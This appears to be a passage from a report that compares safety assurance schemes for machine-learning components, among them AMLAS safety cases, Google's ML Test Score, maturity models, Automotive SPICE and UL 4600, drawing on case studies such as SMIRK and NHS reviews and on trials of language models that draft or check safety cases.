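Booking.com took some thresholds from its own systems. *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020), by researchers with ties to Leiden University, instead compares teams across many organisations. It reports a survey in which 313 people described the practices their teams followed and the effects they perceived. Certain sets of practices were associated with better software quality, traceability and teamwork. However, the same people rated both the practices and the effects, so someone with a high opinion of the team may have rated everything highly.

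*The State of Software Engineering Practices for Machine Learning* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2022) added a maturity model that compares a team with the others in its data. Larger and more experienced teams tended to follow more practices. The most popular practices were not always the most useful. For example, many teams wrote reusable scripts for cleaning data, but this had little effect on whether they could reproduce their results. Teams tended to neglect practices for trustworthy ML, which include measures for robustness and fairness. This is the closest the survey comes to identifying a safety gap, although it identifies missing practices, not particular hazards. The group's journal article, *Software engineering practices for machine learning* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2024), also covers the adoption of practices, their effects and team assessment.

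Deve's (2024) thesis, *The data-driven development of a maturity model for machine learning teams*, builds on the group's catalogue of practices. Deve sorted 45 practices into maturity levels using survey data from 139 teams. Practices that most teams follow went into the lower levels, and rarer ones into the higher levels. Seventeen practices had no adoption data, so Deve placed those by judgement. Teams assess themselves against the levels, each of which requires particular groups of practices.

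| Level | Name | Examples of practices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | None |
| 2 | Basic | Continuously measure the model's quality |
| 3 | Progressed | Monitor models in use |
| 4 | Optimised | Return automatically to an earlier model; enforce fairness and privacy |
| 5 | Proactively optimised | Continuously check input data; test for social bias |
| 6 | Perfected | Perform risk assessments; have the application audited |

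This order makes sense as a path for improvement, since a new team can begin with what most others already do. But it is nearly backwards as a guide to safety, because hazard analysis has to come before the first stage of AMLAS, whereas a team can reach level 5 here without assessing any risks. Deve had no data on how many teams perform risk assessments and put the practice near the top because it seemed to need more effort than practices such as telling users that a product contains ML.

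The teams that tried the model found it useful, but told Deve that their level did not fully reflect their maturity. They also wanted a scoring method that made teams easier to compare. A team that lacks only one of the practices for a level can look much weaker than it is. If the missing practice is a risk assessment, though, a low level may be appropriate.

### Capability ratings for car suppliers

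Carmakers use another graded scheme, Automotive SPICE, to evaluate how suppliers develop software and electronics. Version 4.0 added processes for machine learning. *Automotive SPICE Guidelines* (2026), from the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA), contains the current rules for assessors, which apply to version 4.1.

Assessors rate the supplier's work, not the finished product. They interview staff and examine documents and data from the supplier's tools. Five processes deal with ML, and most resemble a stage of AMLAS.

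| Process | Subject | Closest AMLAS stage |
|---|---|---|
| MLE.1 | Requirements for the ML component | 2. Requirements |
| MLE.2 | The component's architecture | 4. Learning |
| MLE.3 | Training | 4. Learning |
| MLE.4 | Testing the trained model and the version that runs in the car | 5. Verification and part of 6. Deployment |
| SUP.11 | Managing the data | 3. Data |

None of the five corresponds to Stage 1, where an AMLAS team links the component's requirements to the hazards of the whole vehicle.

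UL's *Automotive Spice Pocket Guide* (2024) describes each process by its purpose, the results it should achieve, practices that usually produce those results, and documents that could prove they were achieved. A supplier earns level 1 by achieving the process's purpose. At level 2 it also plans and controls the work and its documents, and at level 3 it follows a standard process defined by the company. VDA gives no rating rules for the two higher levels because most assessments in the industry stop at level 3.

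VDA limits the rating for a supplier's test approach to "partially" achieved if the supplier uses the test data for major changes to the model. This rule can help an assessor catch a weakness that matters for safety. Suppose a supplier finds that its pedestrian detector fails in fog, adjusts the model and tests it again on the same images. After several rounds, the detector may pass because the engineers have fitted it to those images. VDA also requires the supplier to check after a failed test whether the data is still reliable, and the supplier may need a new set. AMLAS keeps verification data from developers to prevent them from fitting the model to it.

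A supplier also cannot easily hide missing work, because an assessor cannot drop a process from the assessment just for lack of evidence and would normally rate it as not achieved. The sponsor, which may be a carmaker or the supplier itself, has to approve any exclusion.

The sponsor also chooses which processes to assess. VDA recommends a core set, including project management and quality assurance, plus at least one engineering group, such as system, software, hardware or machine learning engineering. A supplier's good rating is therefore evidence about its ML work only if the assessors included the machine learning group.

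Even a full set of good ratings would not show that the safety targets were well chosen. The ML requirements come from the software requirements, and if those contain a figure borrowed from elsewhere, as SMIRK's 93% was, the supplier can trace it faithfully through training and testing and earn a high rating. The records would still be useful in a safety case as evidence that engineers worked in an orderly way. VDA sees the hardware processes as the kind of quality-management evidence that ISO 26262 requires, and the ML processes could serve the same purpose.

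### Little public experience with the ML processes

No supplier appears to have published its ratings for the ML processes or described a gap that an assessment found. The available accounts come mostly from people who write the rules, train assessors or sell advice. Kugler Maag's *Machine Learning Engineering meets Automotive SPICE* is an interview, from before version 4.0, with an assessor who helped develop the processes. He or she says several customers were very interested in having their work assessed, which shows some demand, but the consultancy had a commercial interest in that demand.

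Training slides from intacs (2025), the international body that certifies assessors, tell teams to check whether ordinary software could solve the problem, whether they can get data for the whole operating range in time, and whether the planned hardware is suitable. The first check would have been useful at Booking.com, where simple alternatives often did as well as ageing models. Checking the data early could expose a safety gap. A supplier with no images of snow would learn, before training a model, that it had to collect some or restrict where the car may drive.

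In *Critical Analysis of ASPICE 4.0 Machine Learning Engineering Process Requirements*, Lami and Falcini (2026) compare the requirements with current ML development and call them a "first baseline". They offer their criticism for use in the next revision.

Complaints about Automotive SPICE in general are easier to find. *The Cure for Overgrown Process Garden*, an SAE paper, describes engineers who struggle to interpret requirements written in assessors' language and who see the standard as a burden that slows development. The complaint is not specific to the ML processes, but the teams that must follow them may have little experience of such assessments. Such a team could produce the documents an assessor expects without changing how it chooses data or tests models. The rule on reusing test data works only if the assessor can find out what the engineers actually did.

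## Effort and expertise

Engineers complain that Automotive SPICE slows development, but published accounts seldom record how many hours any of these schemes takes. The table covers 14 applications. In one, reported in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote part of an AMLAS safety case for Apollo, the open-source self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They work at York University in Toronto, not at the University of York in England, where AMLAS began.

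| Application | People and organisations | Time | Output | Specialists and outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Bosch and the University of York | Not reported | 17 requirements and a trained detector | AMLAS's creators took part |
| SMIRK | Ten authors from six organisations | Two-year project | 34 artefacts and 185 GB of data | Automotive researchers; a workshop with AMLAS's developers |
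| NHS review | Six authors from four organisations | Three one-hour workshops per manufacturer, plus work between them | Answers to questions on all six stages | Manufacturers' staff; a York co-author |
| Paige Prostate | Seven authors from York, Oxford and Paige | Not reported | Eight hazards and an outline safety case | Clinical, ML and safety staff; a pathology IT manager |
| AI Clinician | A research team with two of AMLAS's creators | Not reported | Four hazardous decisions and a retrained model | Clinicians, over several rounds |
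| Wildfire detection | York and Craft Prospect | Not reported | A safety case covering all six stages | Satellite engineers; a separate organisation for the verification images |
| Driverless train | 16 partners | Three-year project | An argument covering 22 AI concerns | Siemens engineers |
| Naval sensing | Thales UK | Not reported | Not reported | A product safety engineer |
| Baidu Apollo | Three authors from one university | Not reported | 16 artefacts for three of the six stages | Public code and papers instead of company records |
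| Gatik's trucks (UL 4600) | Gatik and two outside companies | Not reported | More than 700 "safety portfolios" | Edge Case to help build the framework; TÜV SÜD to assess it |
| ML Test Score | 36 Google teams | Not reported | Scores on 28 tests per team | The rubric's developers as interviewers |
| Readiness levels | From one reviewer to a panel of everyone with a stake | Not reported | A card for each technology | Engineers and domain experts |
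| Booking.com's framework | 13 practitioners to rate the practices | Monthly ratings, mostly automatic | Ratings on 25 attributes per system | The company's own engineers |
| Deve's maturity model | Survey data from 139 teams | Not reported | 45 practices in six levels | Teams assess themselves |

"Not reported" appears 11 times, ten of them in the time column. The other four entries in that column are not much more helpful. The two years for SMIRK, and the three years and €23 million for the train, cover whole research projects, which also had to develop the technology. The NHS workshops were for discussing AMLAS, not applying it, and Booking.com's monthly ratings are mostly automated.

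### Two years of work on SMIRK

The ten SMIRK authors came from the research institute RISE, Lund University and four companies: Semcon, Infotiv, QRTECH and Combitech. The team built on collaboration that had begun in earlier projects in 2016. Public funders and industry paid equal shares.

All six organisations took part in a workshop to identify hazards. Their representatives later inspected the software requirements and the data specification, each from a perspective that matched their expertise. Each had two weeks to read them alone, and those who found faults checked the corrections.

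Borg and colleagues also used the separate reviews to estimate how much correction work remained. The technique, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. In an invented example, one reviewer finds 12 faults and another finds 10, and six faults are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's faults, and so has probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 20. Together the two have found 16, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see.

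The team had unusually good access to experts. It invited AMLAS's developers to give an interactive workshop to help it apply the method correctly. The person who initiated SOTIF belonged to the team's research network, and RISE was helping to write that standard. Most companies would have to do without this help or pay consultants for it.

Even so, the team spent "substantial time" agreeing on what its measurements meant, including the confusing term "false positive". Borg and colleagues advise companies to train their staff on them. This matters for safety as well as efficiency, because people who misread a false-positive limit may approve the wrong limit.

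The legal obstacles were more serious. The companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions can stall a research project completely. They settled on two measures:

- They removed most of the information about which partner had done what.
- They added disclaimers that SMIRK is only for simulators and that users take all responsibility.

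Borg and colleagues accept that this compromise weakens their study. It also prevents anyone outside the project from working out how much each company contributed. Companies this cautious about a brake that exists only in a simulator are likely to be even more cautious about a product on sale, which may help explain why so few publish their safety cases.

Publishing the data was difficult too. GitHub, which hosts the project's code, recommends keeping each project below 5 GB, and no partner volunteered to store the 185 GB of data indefinitely. After long negotiations, the non-profit AI Sweden agreed to host it. A company that keeps its safety case private avoids such negotiations, but must still store the data for as long as the safety case relies on it.

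### Clinicians, IT staff and safety specialists

The NHS review took less time because neither manufacturer had to build anything. Each manufacturer answered some of the researchers' questions during its three hours of workshop time and others afterwards, because those answers required information from elsewhere in the company. Laher and colleagues do not say how long this extra work took. The need for it suggests that staff who attend such a workshop may not know enough to complete a safety case by themselves.

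The company that predicts unplanned hospital care warned that its ML engineers might see safety as "additional work that takes them away from their core role". It wanted any safety communication to take as little time as possible. That is reasonable, but AMLAS depends on those engineers. They choose the model and know why they rejected the other candidates, so a safety specialist cannot write the development log without them.

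The prostate study needed a wider range of people. Staff with clinical, ML and safety backgrounds identified and rated the hazards together, and the IT manager helped with the technical causes. Jia and colleagues suggest that separating technical failures from clinical hazards lets a hospital use its experts' time better, because a pathologist need not attend a discussion of file transfers.

The hospital also had to connect Paige's software to products from other suppliers, who may not give enough access or help. Jia and colleagues call this one of the main problems of the deployment. Before the software could go live, it had to pass an internal validation and then reviews by the department and the hospital trust.

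Some of this work should be reusable. Because the three hospitals followed the same clinical workflow, a second hospital could start from the existing list of clinical hazards after checking that the list fits local practice. Its IT staff would still have to look for technical causes in their own systems.

### Assessors and interviewers

UL 4600 adds the cost of a self-assessment and an independent audit, but a company can use its own employees for both. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the developer also pays the standard's publisher no fee for conformance.

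The guide gives no typical length or price for an assessment, but it mentions two sources of extra work. The publisher expected to update the standard every year or two, and each update could require changes to existing safety cases. A transition period reduces the pressure by letting developers keep using the older version. There was also no official example of a finished safety case to copy.

Rubrics need fewer specialists. Breck and colleagues do not say how long their 36 interviews at Google took. If each of the 28 tests took five minutes, an interview would take two hours and 20 minutes, and all 36 would take 84 hours. The interviewers would also need time to prepare, and each extra person from the team would add about two hours.

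Booking.com saves most of this time by automating its ratings, but it first had to build the software and agree on the requirements. A firm with a single product would probably spend less time answering the questions by hand than automating the ratings.

### Why the costs do not compare

The few hours for a rubric and the two years for SMIRK measure different work, so they don't show which scheme takes less effort. Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS to run alongside development, so the effort of making the safety case includes producing the evidence. Teams often use a rubric to rate evidence that already exists, such as a test they wrote last year.

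Suppose a team building a stop-sign detector spends 600 hours collecting foggy images and running tests, 100 hours writing a safety argument and three hours in a rubric interview (these figures are invented). The safety case takes 700 hours if all the work of gathering evidence is counted, but only 100 if the team would have done that work anyway. The rubric takes three hours if the team only wants its score, but it leads to 203 hours of work if the interview reveals that nobody monitors the detector and the team spends 200 hours fixing that.

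Most accounts do not separate these kinds of effort, and it may be hard to do so in practice. SMIRK's verification data served both to test the detector and to support the safety argument. At Google, some teams wrote new tests after their interviews, but nobody recorded how long this took.

The Baidu case shows how much work a team can avoid by leaving out the evidence. Apollo has more than 6,000 files and over 28 ML models. Odu and colleagues chose the component that predicts where other road users will go, and used a version of AMLAS adapted for existing systems. They completed the stages on scoping, requirements and deployment, but not those on data, learning and verification. They produced 16 artefacts, fewer than half of SMIRK's 34. They also could not analyse how future changes would affect the safety case, because they had no access to driving or simulation data.

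The Baidu team's hazard analysis was also brief. The team listed five functions of the component and put "wrongly" before each to get five malfunctions, such as wrongly predicting an obstacle's position. The prostate team had used five such guide words. Because the Baidu team used only one, its list has no entry for a prediction that arrives too late or not at all, though either could cause a collision. A low count of artefacts or hours can therefore mean that a team worked efficiently or that it looked for fewer problems.

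### Surveys of people who write safety cases

Interviews with practitioners give a broader picture, though they do not report hours of work either. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for real products. They averaged 16 years of experience in this field, and nine had worked on such arguments in the car industry.

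Thirteen of the 19 respondents named extra work as a barrier, and 12 named poor guidance. These answers concern methods for checking how far to trust a safety case, not writing one. All 19 used some form of review. Some found that reviewing every step of a large argument took a lot of work, and that managers were reluctant to delay a project for it.

The burden is clearest in methods that calculate confidence as a number. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial safety case with about 500 nodes (claims, items of evidence and other elements of the diagram). One method needs two numbers for each node, or 1,000 in total. Another needs four for each node at the bottom of the argument and three for each node above, or between 1,500 and 2,000 in total. At one minute per number, an expert would need between 17 and 33 hours to enter them, and choosing a defensible number would usually take longer.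 Only two of the 19 practitioners had used such a method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of these methods.

Looking for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, can be worth the effort. Twelve of the practitioners had done this. One worked at a company that had already written safety cases for several releases of its product. When the team first looked for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had missed before, and about 12 were difficult to fix. But it is hard to know when to stop looking, so a manager cannot easily budget for this work.

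Diemert and colleagues also summarise five earlier studies of practitioners, with 10, 52, 31, 9 and 31 participants. With their own 19, the total is 152, or slightly fewer if anyone took part twice. None of the summaries includes the hours spent on a safety case. In the oldest study, from 2008, ten engineers at three Swedish car companies expected a safety case to add to their workload because it would not replace any other task.

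The smallest of the five is *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), for which Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees included developers, safety analysts, two assessors from a US federal agency and two university researchers. They considered the diagrams easy to read but thought that writing a convincing argument took special skill and considerable experience. Such experience is scarce, partly because companies keep their safety cases confidential and newcomers have few real examples to learn from.

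The nine said the biggest challenge was finding their way around a large safety case, followed by keeping it up to date when the software changes. Both problems should be worse for ML components that a company retrains often, since each new model may need new test results. Seven of the nine recommended starting the safety case early and updating it as the product develops. One safety analyst valued the effort because writing down an argument "forces you to be more rigorous in your thinking".

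The participants in these studies were small groups of volunteers, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts and interested enough in safety cases to talk about them. People who tried the approach and gave up are probably missing, so the studies may understate the difficulties.

### Drafting and checking with language models

Large safety cases are an obvious target for automation. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites air traffic control, where a safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Writing and maintaining one can take several months. Reviewers may have to search all this text for the argument, and some check the presentation more carefully than the reasoning.

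Yu and colleagues asked four language models to review safety cases and similar arguments from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to write the models' instructions. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real faults, but they also invented things and made comments too general to be useful, so a person still had to check and refine each review. Yu and colleagues rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but these ratings don't measure how much time a reviewer saves.

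After writing its safety case by hand, the Baidu team gave a language model the 16 artefacts and other software engineering knowledge, and had it write the safety case again. Odu and colleagues conclude that combining experts with language models is promising. But people had already identified the hazards and written the requirements, so the trial could show only whether a model can help put the argument together afterwards.

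Measured time savings are hard to find in research on using language models to produce or assess assurance arguments. Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 works on the subject for NASA in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. Six gave cost as a reason for using language models. Eight described a test of the models' performance, and Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had shown that the idea works.

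They had several objections to the tests. Some researchers tested a model's knowledge of safety case notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. In one test, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the human-written ones. But the published examples were older than the models' training data, so a model may have been repeating text it was trained on. The examples were also much smaller than a real safety case.

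Their more basic objection to the promised savings is that most of the effort in a safety case goes into gathering data and thinking about it, so automating the writing may save little. Someone must also supervise the model, which is a different task from writing the argument, and nobody yet knows how well people do it. A busy engineer given a fluent draft might be tempted to skip the thinking.

These trials used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much stronger, so they probably make fewer of these errors and can do more of the analysis. That weakens the claim that only the typing can be automated, but it also makes supervision harder to study, because people tend to check less carefully when mistakes are rare. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) proposes automating part of the checking too, by training a second model on experts' judgements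 to grade the first model's objections.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes struggle that helps people produce a good safety case from struggle that hinders them. Searching 400 documents for a test result is probably the kind that hinders, and a language model could take it over with little loss. Deciding how many missed pedestrians are acceptable is the kind that helps. Bloomfield expects that engineers who now have to justify using AI for this work will one day have to justify not using it.

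Before then, somebody will have to measure the alternatives. Graydon and Lehman point out that a language model can fairly be compared with other aids as well as with engineers working unaided. A printed checklist of common defeaters, for example, might help engineers nearly as much and would need far less supervision.

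## Which kind of scheme practitioners found more usable

Practitioners' accounts suggest that rubrics are easier to start and quicker to act on, while safety arguments are more useful to outside reviewers and for deciding whether to release a dangerous product. These accounts describe the two kinds of scheme separately. No published study appears to have used both a safety argument and a graded rubric with the same team or on the same ML component. There also seems to be no experiment comparing how many faults engineers found using a safety argument with how many others found using a checklist.

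### Why nobody has made a direct comparison

Cost is one reason the schemes are hard to compare directly. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, points out that a single form of safety assurance is already expensive, so senior managers are unlikely to approve doing the work twice. A team that did it twice would also bring what it had learned from the first scheme to the second. Using two teams would avoid that problem, but they would probably differ in skill, product and customers.

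Habli and Hawkins helped create AMLAS, and all three authors work at York, yet they frankly call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main study of effectiveness relied on earlier literature and interviewees' accounts of their own work, and the success stories from big projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". They add that most other safety activities have the same problem, because their effects are very hard to measure.

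Habli and colleagues want researchers to test rival explanations of how safety cases affect engineers. Writing the argument may help engineers understand their system better or, at worst, may only give them the impression that the work was valuable. An engineer's praise for a safety case could reflect either effect, which seriously limits what all the statements that follow can show.

The evidence for other schemes is little better. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reports that two-thirds of tools for responsible AI give users no sign of any evidence that they work. It distinguishes usability (ease of use) from effectiveness (the ability to find problems, suggest suitable solutions and improve a team's practices). Its own framework has so far been tried on two real systems and reviewed by experienced practitioners, who judged how usable it was likely to be.

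A scheme can be easy to use but of little practical help. It therefore helps to ask whether a team can start without a specialist, whether the result identifies what to fix, whether an outsider can review it, and whether it supports a decision to release the product.

### Starting without a specialist

A team can begin the ML Test Score by reading 28 short statements and asking which are true of its system, but scoring the answers correctly is harder. At Google, the rubric's developers conducted the interviews, and their follow-up questions exposed some of the worst gaps. The speech team that believed its system could not be biased might well have given itself credit if nobody had asked about particular groups of speakers.

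The nine practitioners whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed found safety cases easier to read than to write. One of the two US federal assessors said of the diagrams, "You can easily build it in your brain." But in a follow-up survey, respondents rated ease of engagement lowest of four benefits, at 3.14 out of 5. Communication and more rigorous thinking each received 3.86, and help with novel systems 3.71. These averages fit seven respondents rather than nine, in which case the gap between the highest and lowest would be only five points summed across respondents. The survey is far too small to rank the benefits reliably.

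An engineer new to safety cases can learn to write one. In MedTech Spectrum's *From Infusion Pumps to Algorithms*, a medical device developer recalls having to write one in 2017 for a submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and not seeing what it could add to the design documents, risk files and test reports the team already produced. After reading a lot and starting the argument during design, the developer came to value the safety case and now recommends safety cases for clinical AI. The endorsement is sincere but has little evidence behind it, because the article does not describe a fault that the safety case exposed or an AI product that has a safety case.

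AMLAS supplies argument patterns, which are meant to reduce the need for experience. One of Cheng and colleagues' safety analysts had benefited a lot from such patterns, but Habli and colleagues found very few reports of anyone reusing them, particularly between organisations, mainly because so few people publish their experiences. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy also offers a prototype tool for the diagram program Microsoft Visio. It guides a team through the AMLAS activities, assembles the safety case as the team adds artefacts, and shows how much work remains.

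Murray Ireland, head of autonomous systems at Craft Prospect, endorses AMLAS on the centre's website. He says that working with York and using AMLAS helped the company "understand the process of deploying and assuring" ML components in small satellites, and that it now uses the method in other space projects. AMLAS's creators chose to publish this statement, and they had worked with Craft Prospect on the wildfire detector. The statement is fair evidence that the company wanted to keep using AMLAS, but it doesn't show that the company could have started without their help.

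The two manufacturers in the NHS review accepted the ideas behind AMLAS more readily than its paperwork. One of them, as we saw, feared that ML engineers would see safety as extra work. Laher and colleagues also report a view from the workshops that software should complete most of the logs. The same manufacturer suggested a way to shorten the development log:

1. The project's owner maps out the development process.
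2. The ML engineers mark the stages that most affect the model's performance.
3. The team logs every change at those stages and leaves out the rest.

Choosing which changes to log by their effect on performance would save time, but a change that barely affects the average could still harm a small group of patients, and the team would have no record of it. Laher and colleagues suggest linking the logged changes to the safety requirements, which would help if the team also used those requirements to decide what to log.

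Automatic logs have a limit too. Software can record that someone changed a threshold on Tuesday, but the engineer has to explain why.

### Finding out what to fix

Graded schemes have a clear advantage here because each unmet item is a task. For example, a team that loses a point because it cannot return to an earlier model knows it needs to build a way to do so. Breck and colleagues designed their rubric with this in mind, modelling it on Test Certified, an earlier Google programme that rated teams' ordinary software testing on a series of levels. They say the programme was very successful in persuading teams to adopt good practices, but they give no figures.

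The drawback is that Google's scoring rule leads a team to work first on its weakest group of tests, which may not cover the failures that would hurt someone.

A safety argument is more likely to leave a team with questions. One safety analyst in Cheng and colleagues' study said that when you write the argument down, "you start realizing all the questions in your mind", and gave the example of an assumption that nobody had evidence for. Answering such a question may take weeks and may show that the design has to change. An academic researcher in the same study thought this was the point of building a safety case, which should influence design decisions. So the team has to start the argument early, because it will be reluctant to reopen the design once the product is finished.

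The NHS workshops allow a rough comparison of what the two kinds of scheme prompt a team to check. The manufacturer that predicts hospital admissions wanted teams using AMLAS to test whether a model treats disadvantaged groups fairly. Participants also could not agree on which of AMLAS's four data properties, if any, covers drift. Teams can add both topics under AMLAS, but they have to think of them on their own. The ML Test Score, a free checklist, had for years included a test for unfair treatment of groups and several for changes in live data.

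### Letting an outsider check the work

People who have to judge someone else's product speak most favorably of safety arguments. One of the federal assessors told Cheng and colleagues that a safety case lets a manufacturer present its design to "somebody who doesn't know anything about it". It also helps the assessor explain exactly what is wrong, so the manufacturer understands what the regulator is looking for. Seven of the nine participants mentioned communication as a benefit.

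The GSN standard, which Yu and colleagues used to instruct their language models, also gives reviewers four kinds of check for working through an argument. A reviewer identifies the claims and the evidence for each, looks for structural faults such as circular reasoning, and checks that the argument is complete and unambiguous. The reviewer then looks for reasons its claims might be false.

An outsider who learns that a team scored 3 on Google's rubric gets a rough idea of the team's testing. The rubric also requires the team to document its manual tests, so the outsider could ask for those results. The results would show whether a test took place, but not necessarily why its pass mark was safe.

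However, large safety cases are hard to review, which Cheng and colleagues' participants blamed on poor software as well as size. Both assessors said manufacturers had begun to submit safety cases written with commercial tools, which were usually easier to review.

Some participants also thought safety cases were too flexible. The manufacturer decides what to argue, so it may overlook a danger or have an interest in leaving it out. An assessor with a fixed list can at least see which item is missing. Seven participants recommended involving a wider range of people in the analysis, including external reviewers.

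Confidentiality can prevent a full review under either kind of scheme. Because of its intellectual property, the breast-screening company in the NHS review could not fully explain how it chose between models. Without those reasons, an outsider cannot check an important part of the safety argument. A rubric would let the company disclose less, but it would also give the reviewer less information.

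Reviewers do not all need to be safety experts. *Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders’ cross-validation* describes the Aspen project, in which developers, operators and users of a software service used GSN to argue for and against its dependability. The idea was that people who would suffer from one another's false claims would have a reason to check them. Service failures still occurred, so the reviews did not catch everything, but the service might have failed more often without them.

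### Deciding whether to release a product

Widespread use of safety cases is weak evidence that practitioners prefer them, because engineers in some industries have little choice. Cheng and colleagues noted in 2018 that the FDA had asked makers of infusion pumps to submit safety cases for approval, and that the UK Ministry of Defence required them from its contractors.

Where companies have more freedom, the link to release decisions is weaker. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, six of whom had used the results of a confidence assessment (a check on how far to trust a safety case) in a decision about deployment. The others may still have relied on the safety case itself.

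Most of the 19 respondents disliked using a number to express how likely an argument is to be right. Their answer is not evidence against graded schemes such as the ML Test Score, where a point records only that a team runs a certain test.

Rubrics can help a team refuse a release, as the ML Test Score did for Varanovich. A low score can be a good reason to wait, and an engineer who has to disagree with a manager may find it easier to point to than a gap deep in a long argument. But a high score is not enough to justify releasing a product that could injure someone. Breck and colleagues say that teams may reasonably aim for different scores at different stages of development, and they set no score at which a product becomes safe to release.

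### The best case for each side

Supporters of rubrics can argue that a scheme protects nobody if engineers avoid it. ML engineers want to release models, and answering 28 questions takes little of their time. At Google, the questions exposed gaps in products that experienced teams were already running. No published application of AMLAS covers nearly as many teams as the 36 at Google.

A counterargument is that a team building a brake or a dosing program also has to identify the hazards specific to its product, which no general list of engineering practices can do for it.

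The argument-based approach is strongest where no suitable checklist exists. As an academic researcher in Cheng and colleagues' study said, "You can't regulate something that doesn't exist." A safety case starts from the product's own hazards, so the developer can write one without waiting for a checklist.

Critics reply that people who set out to argue that a product is safe will look for evidence that it is. Habli and colleagues consider this risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. They also cite the view that the effort would be better spent on strict, industry-specific standards. Buhl and colleagues, as quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, report that critics see a risk of false assurance because adequate safety cases are hard to write and review. They add that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective despite the lack of evidence.

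For a product that can injure people, relying on a rubric alone seems a more serious problem than confirmation bias in a safety case. Outside reviewers and a deliberate search for defeaters can reduce that bias, though not remove it. Extra points on a rubric cannot make up for a hazard that nobody has identified. A full safety case would be hard to justify for a travel recommendation, because the user can ignore a bad suggestion.

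### Scoring SMIRK with Google's rubric

SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake, has a public safety case, so an outsider can try Google's rubric on the same ML component. The scores below are illustrative and were made for this comparison, not by SMIRK's developers or Google. Each rubric item gets half a point if the public documents describe either a manual check and its results or an equivalent review process, and zero otherwise. The totals could be too low, because SMIRK's developers may have run tests they didn't describe.

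| Group | What earns half a point | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Checking the data against the project's own requirements | 0.5 |
| Model development | Reviewing code and storing versions; measuring quality in subgroups; comparing results by age and gender | 1.5 |
| Infrastructure | Checking the model's quality before release | 0.5 |
| Monitoring | Nothing | 0 |

The project received the point for code review because RISE's *SMIRK*, its public code page, requires outside contributions to be reviewed before merging. It received the half-point for infrastructure because engineers independently tested the finished model.

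SMIRK's final score is the lowest total, 0, which on Google's scale means it is more of a research project than a product. That is correct, since RISE itself calls SMIRK a research prototype.

Zero seems the better score for monitoring, though this is open to dispute. SMIRK's anomaly detector automatically compares images with the training data while the system runs, but it only makes SMIRK ignore a detection. Google's test that live inputs fit expectations is meant to alert the team. If the detector counted as this test, monitoring would earn a full point and the final score would rise to 0.5.

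Scoring SMIRK in this way raises practical questions that its safety case could leave aside because nobody will drive the car:

- Who would find out if the detector got worse after release?
- How old could the model become before it needed retraining?
- How would engineers return thousands of cars to an earlier version?
- Would a simpler detector work as well?

A car maker would need answers to the first three before selling such a system, but a team focused on the argument for its current model could easily postpone them.

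The safety case contains the two hazards, a missed pedestrian and ghost braking, and the reasons for treating them differently. None of the 28 tests would have prompted the team to write these down. If RISE swapped the two limits, SMIRK could brake for nothing far more often but would have to find nearly every pedestrian. This would greatly change the car's safety, but SMIRK's score would stay the same.

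Neither scheme would have led the team to the problem with the construction worker. The rubric would have given another half-point for automating the existing checks, which would not have revealed the problem, but no extra credit for adding clothing to the subgroups.

The example also supports the complaint from Google's image teams, because four of the seven data tests hardly suit SMIRK's detector. The detector has one main input, a camera image, so it makes little sense to test the value and cost of each input separately or measure how quickly the team can add new ones. The pedestrians are simulated, so there is no private data to protect.

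### Schemes that combine lists and arguments

Using both a list and an argument is natural, since a list helps people remember and an argument makes them give reasons. UL 4600 combines the two by giving developers prompts they have to consider when writing their own arguments.

Nine of the 19 people Diemert and colleagues interviewed used checklists, often based on UL 4600, to assess safety cases. This is probably the best evidence of what experienced people do when they are free to choose, and they used checklists and arguments together. But the interviewees already worked with safety cases, so the finding cannot show whether a team used to rubrics would want to add an argument.

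A less well-known combination is SCSC-153B, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, which a working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) wrote for developers, safety engineers, managers and regulators. It lists objectives at three levels:

- Computation covers a single function, such as planning a route.
- Autonomy architecture covers how the system tolerates faults, for example by checking that its sensors work.
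- Platform covers what the whole product, such as a self-driving car, should and should not do.

Each objective comes with an explanation of why it matters and examples of how a team might meet it. The team either provides evidence that it has met the objective or argues that superficial coverage is enough for its product. The document prescribes no particular form of safety argument. It sometimes uses words such as "suitable", and the team should explain how it interprets them. Like AMLAS and UL 4600, the document leaves the hardest thresholds to the developer.

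SCSC-153B is also partly graded. It discusses how a team could choose techniques according to how critical the system is, and gives a two-level scheme for the computation objectives as an example. These levels describe the demands of the product, whereas Booking.com's maturity levels describe how well a team has met a set of requirements.

One appendix maps AMLAS to the objectives at a high level, and another compares the objectives with UL 4600. A team that has used AMLAS could start from the first appendix to see what else it needs to cover. For example, one platform objective is "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined", and AMLAS leaves most of this work to other methods.

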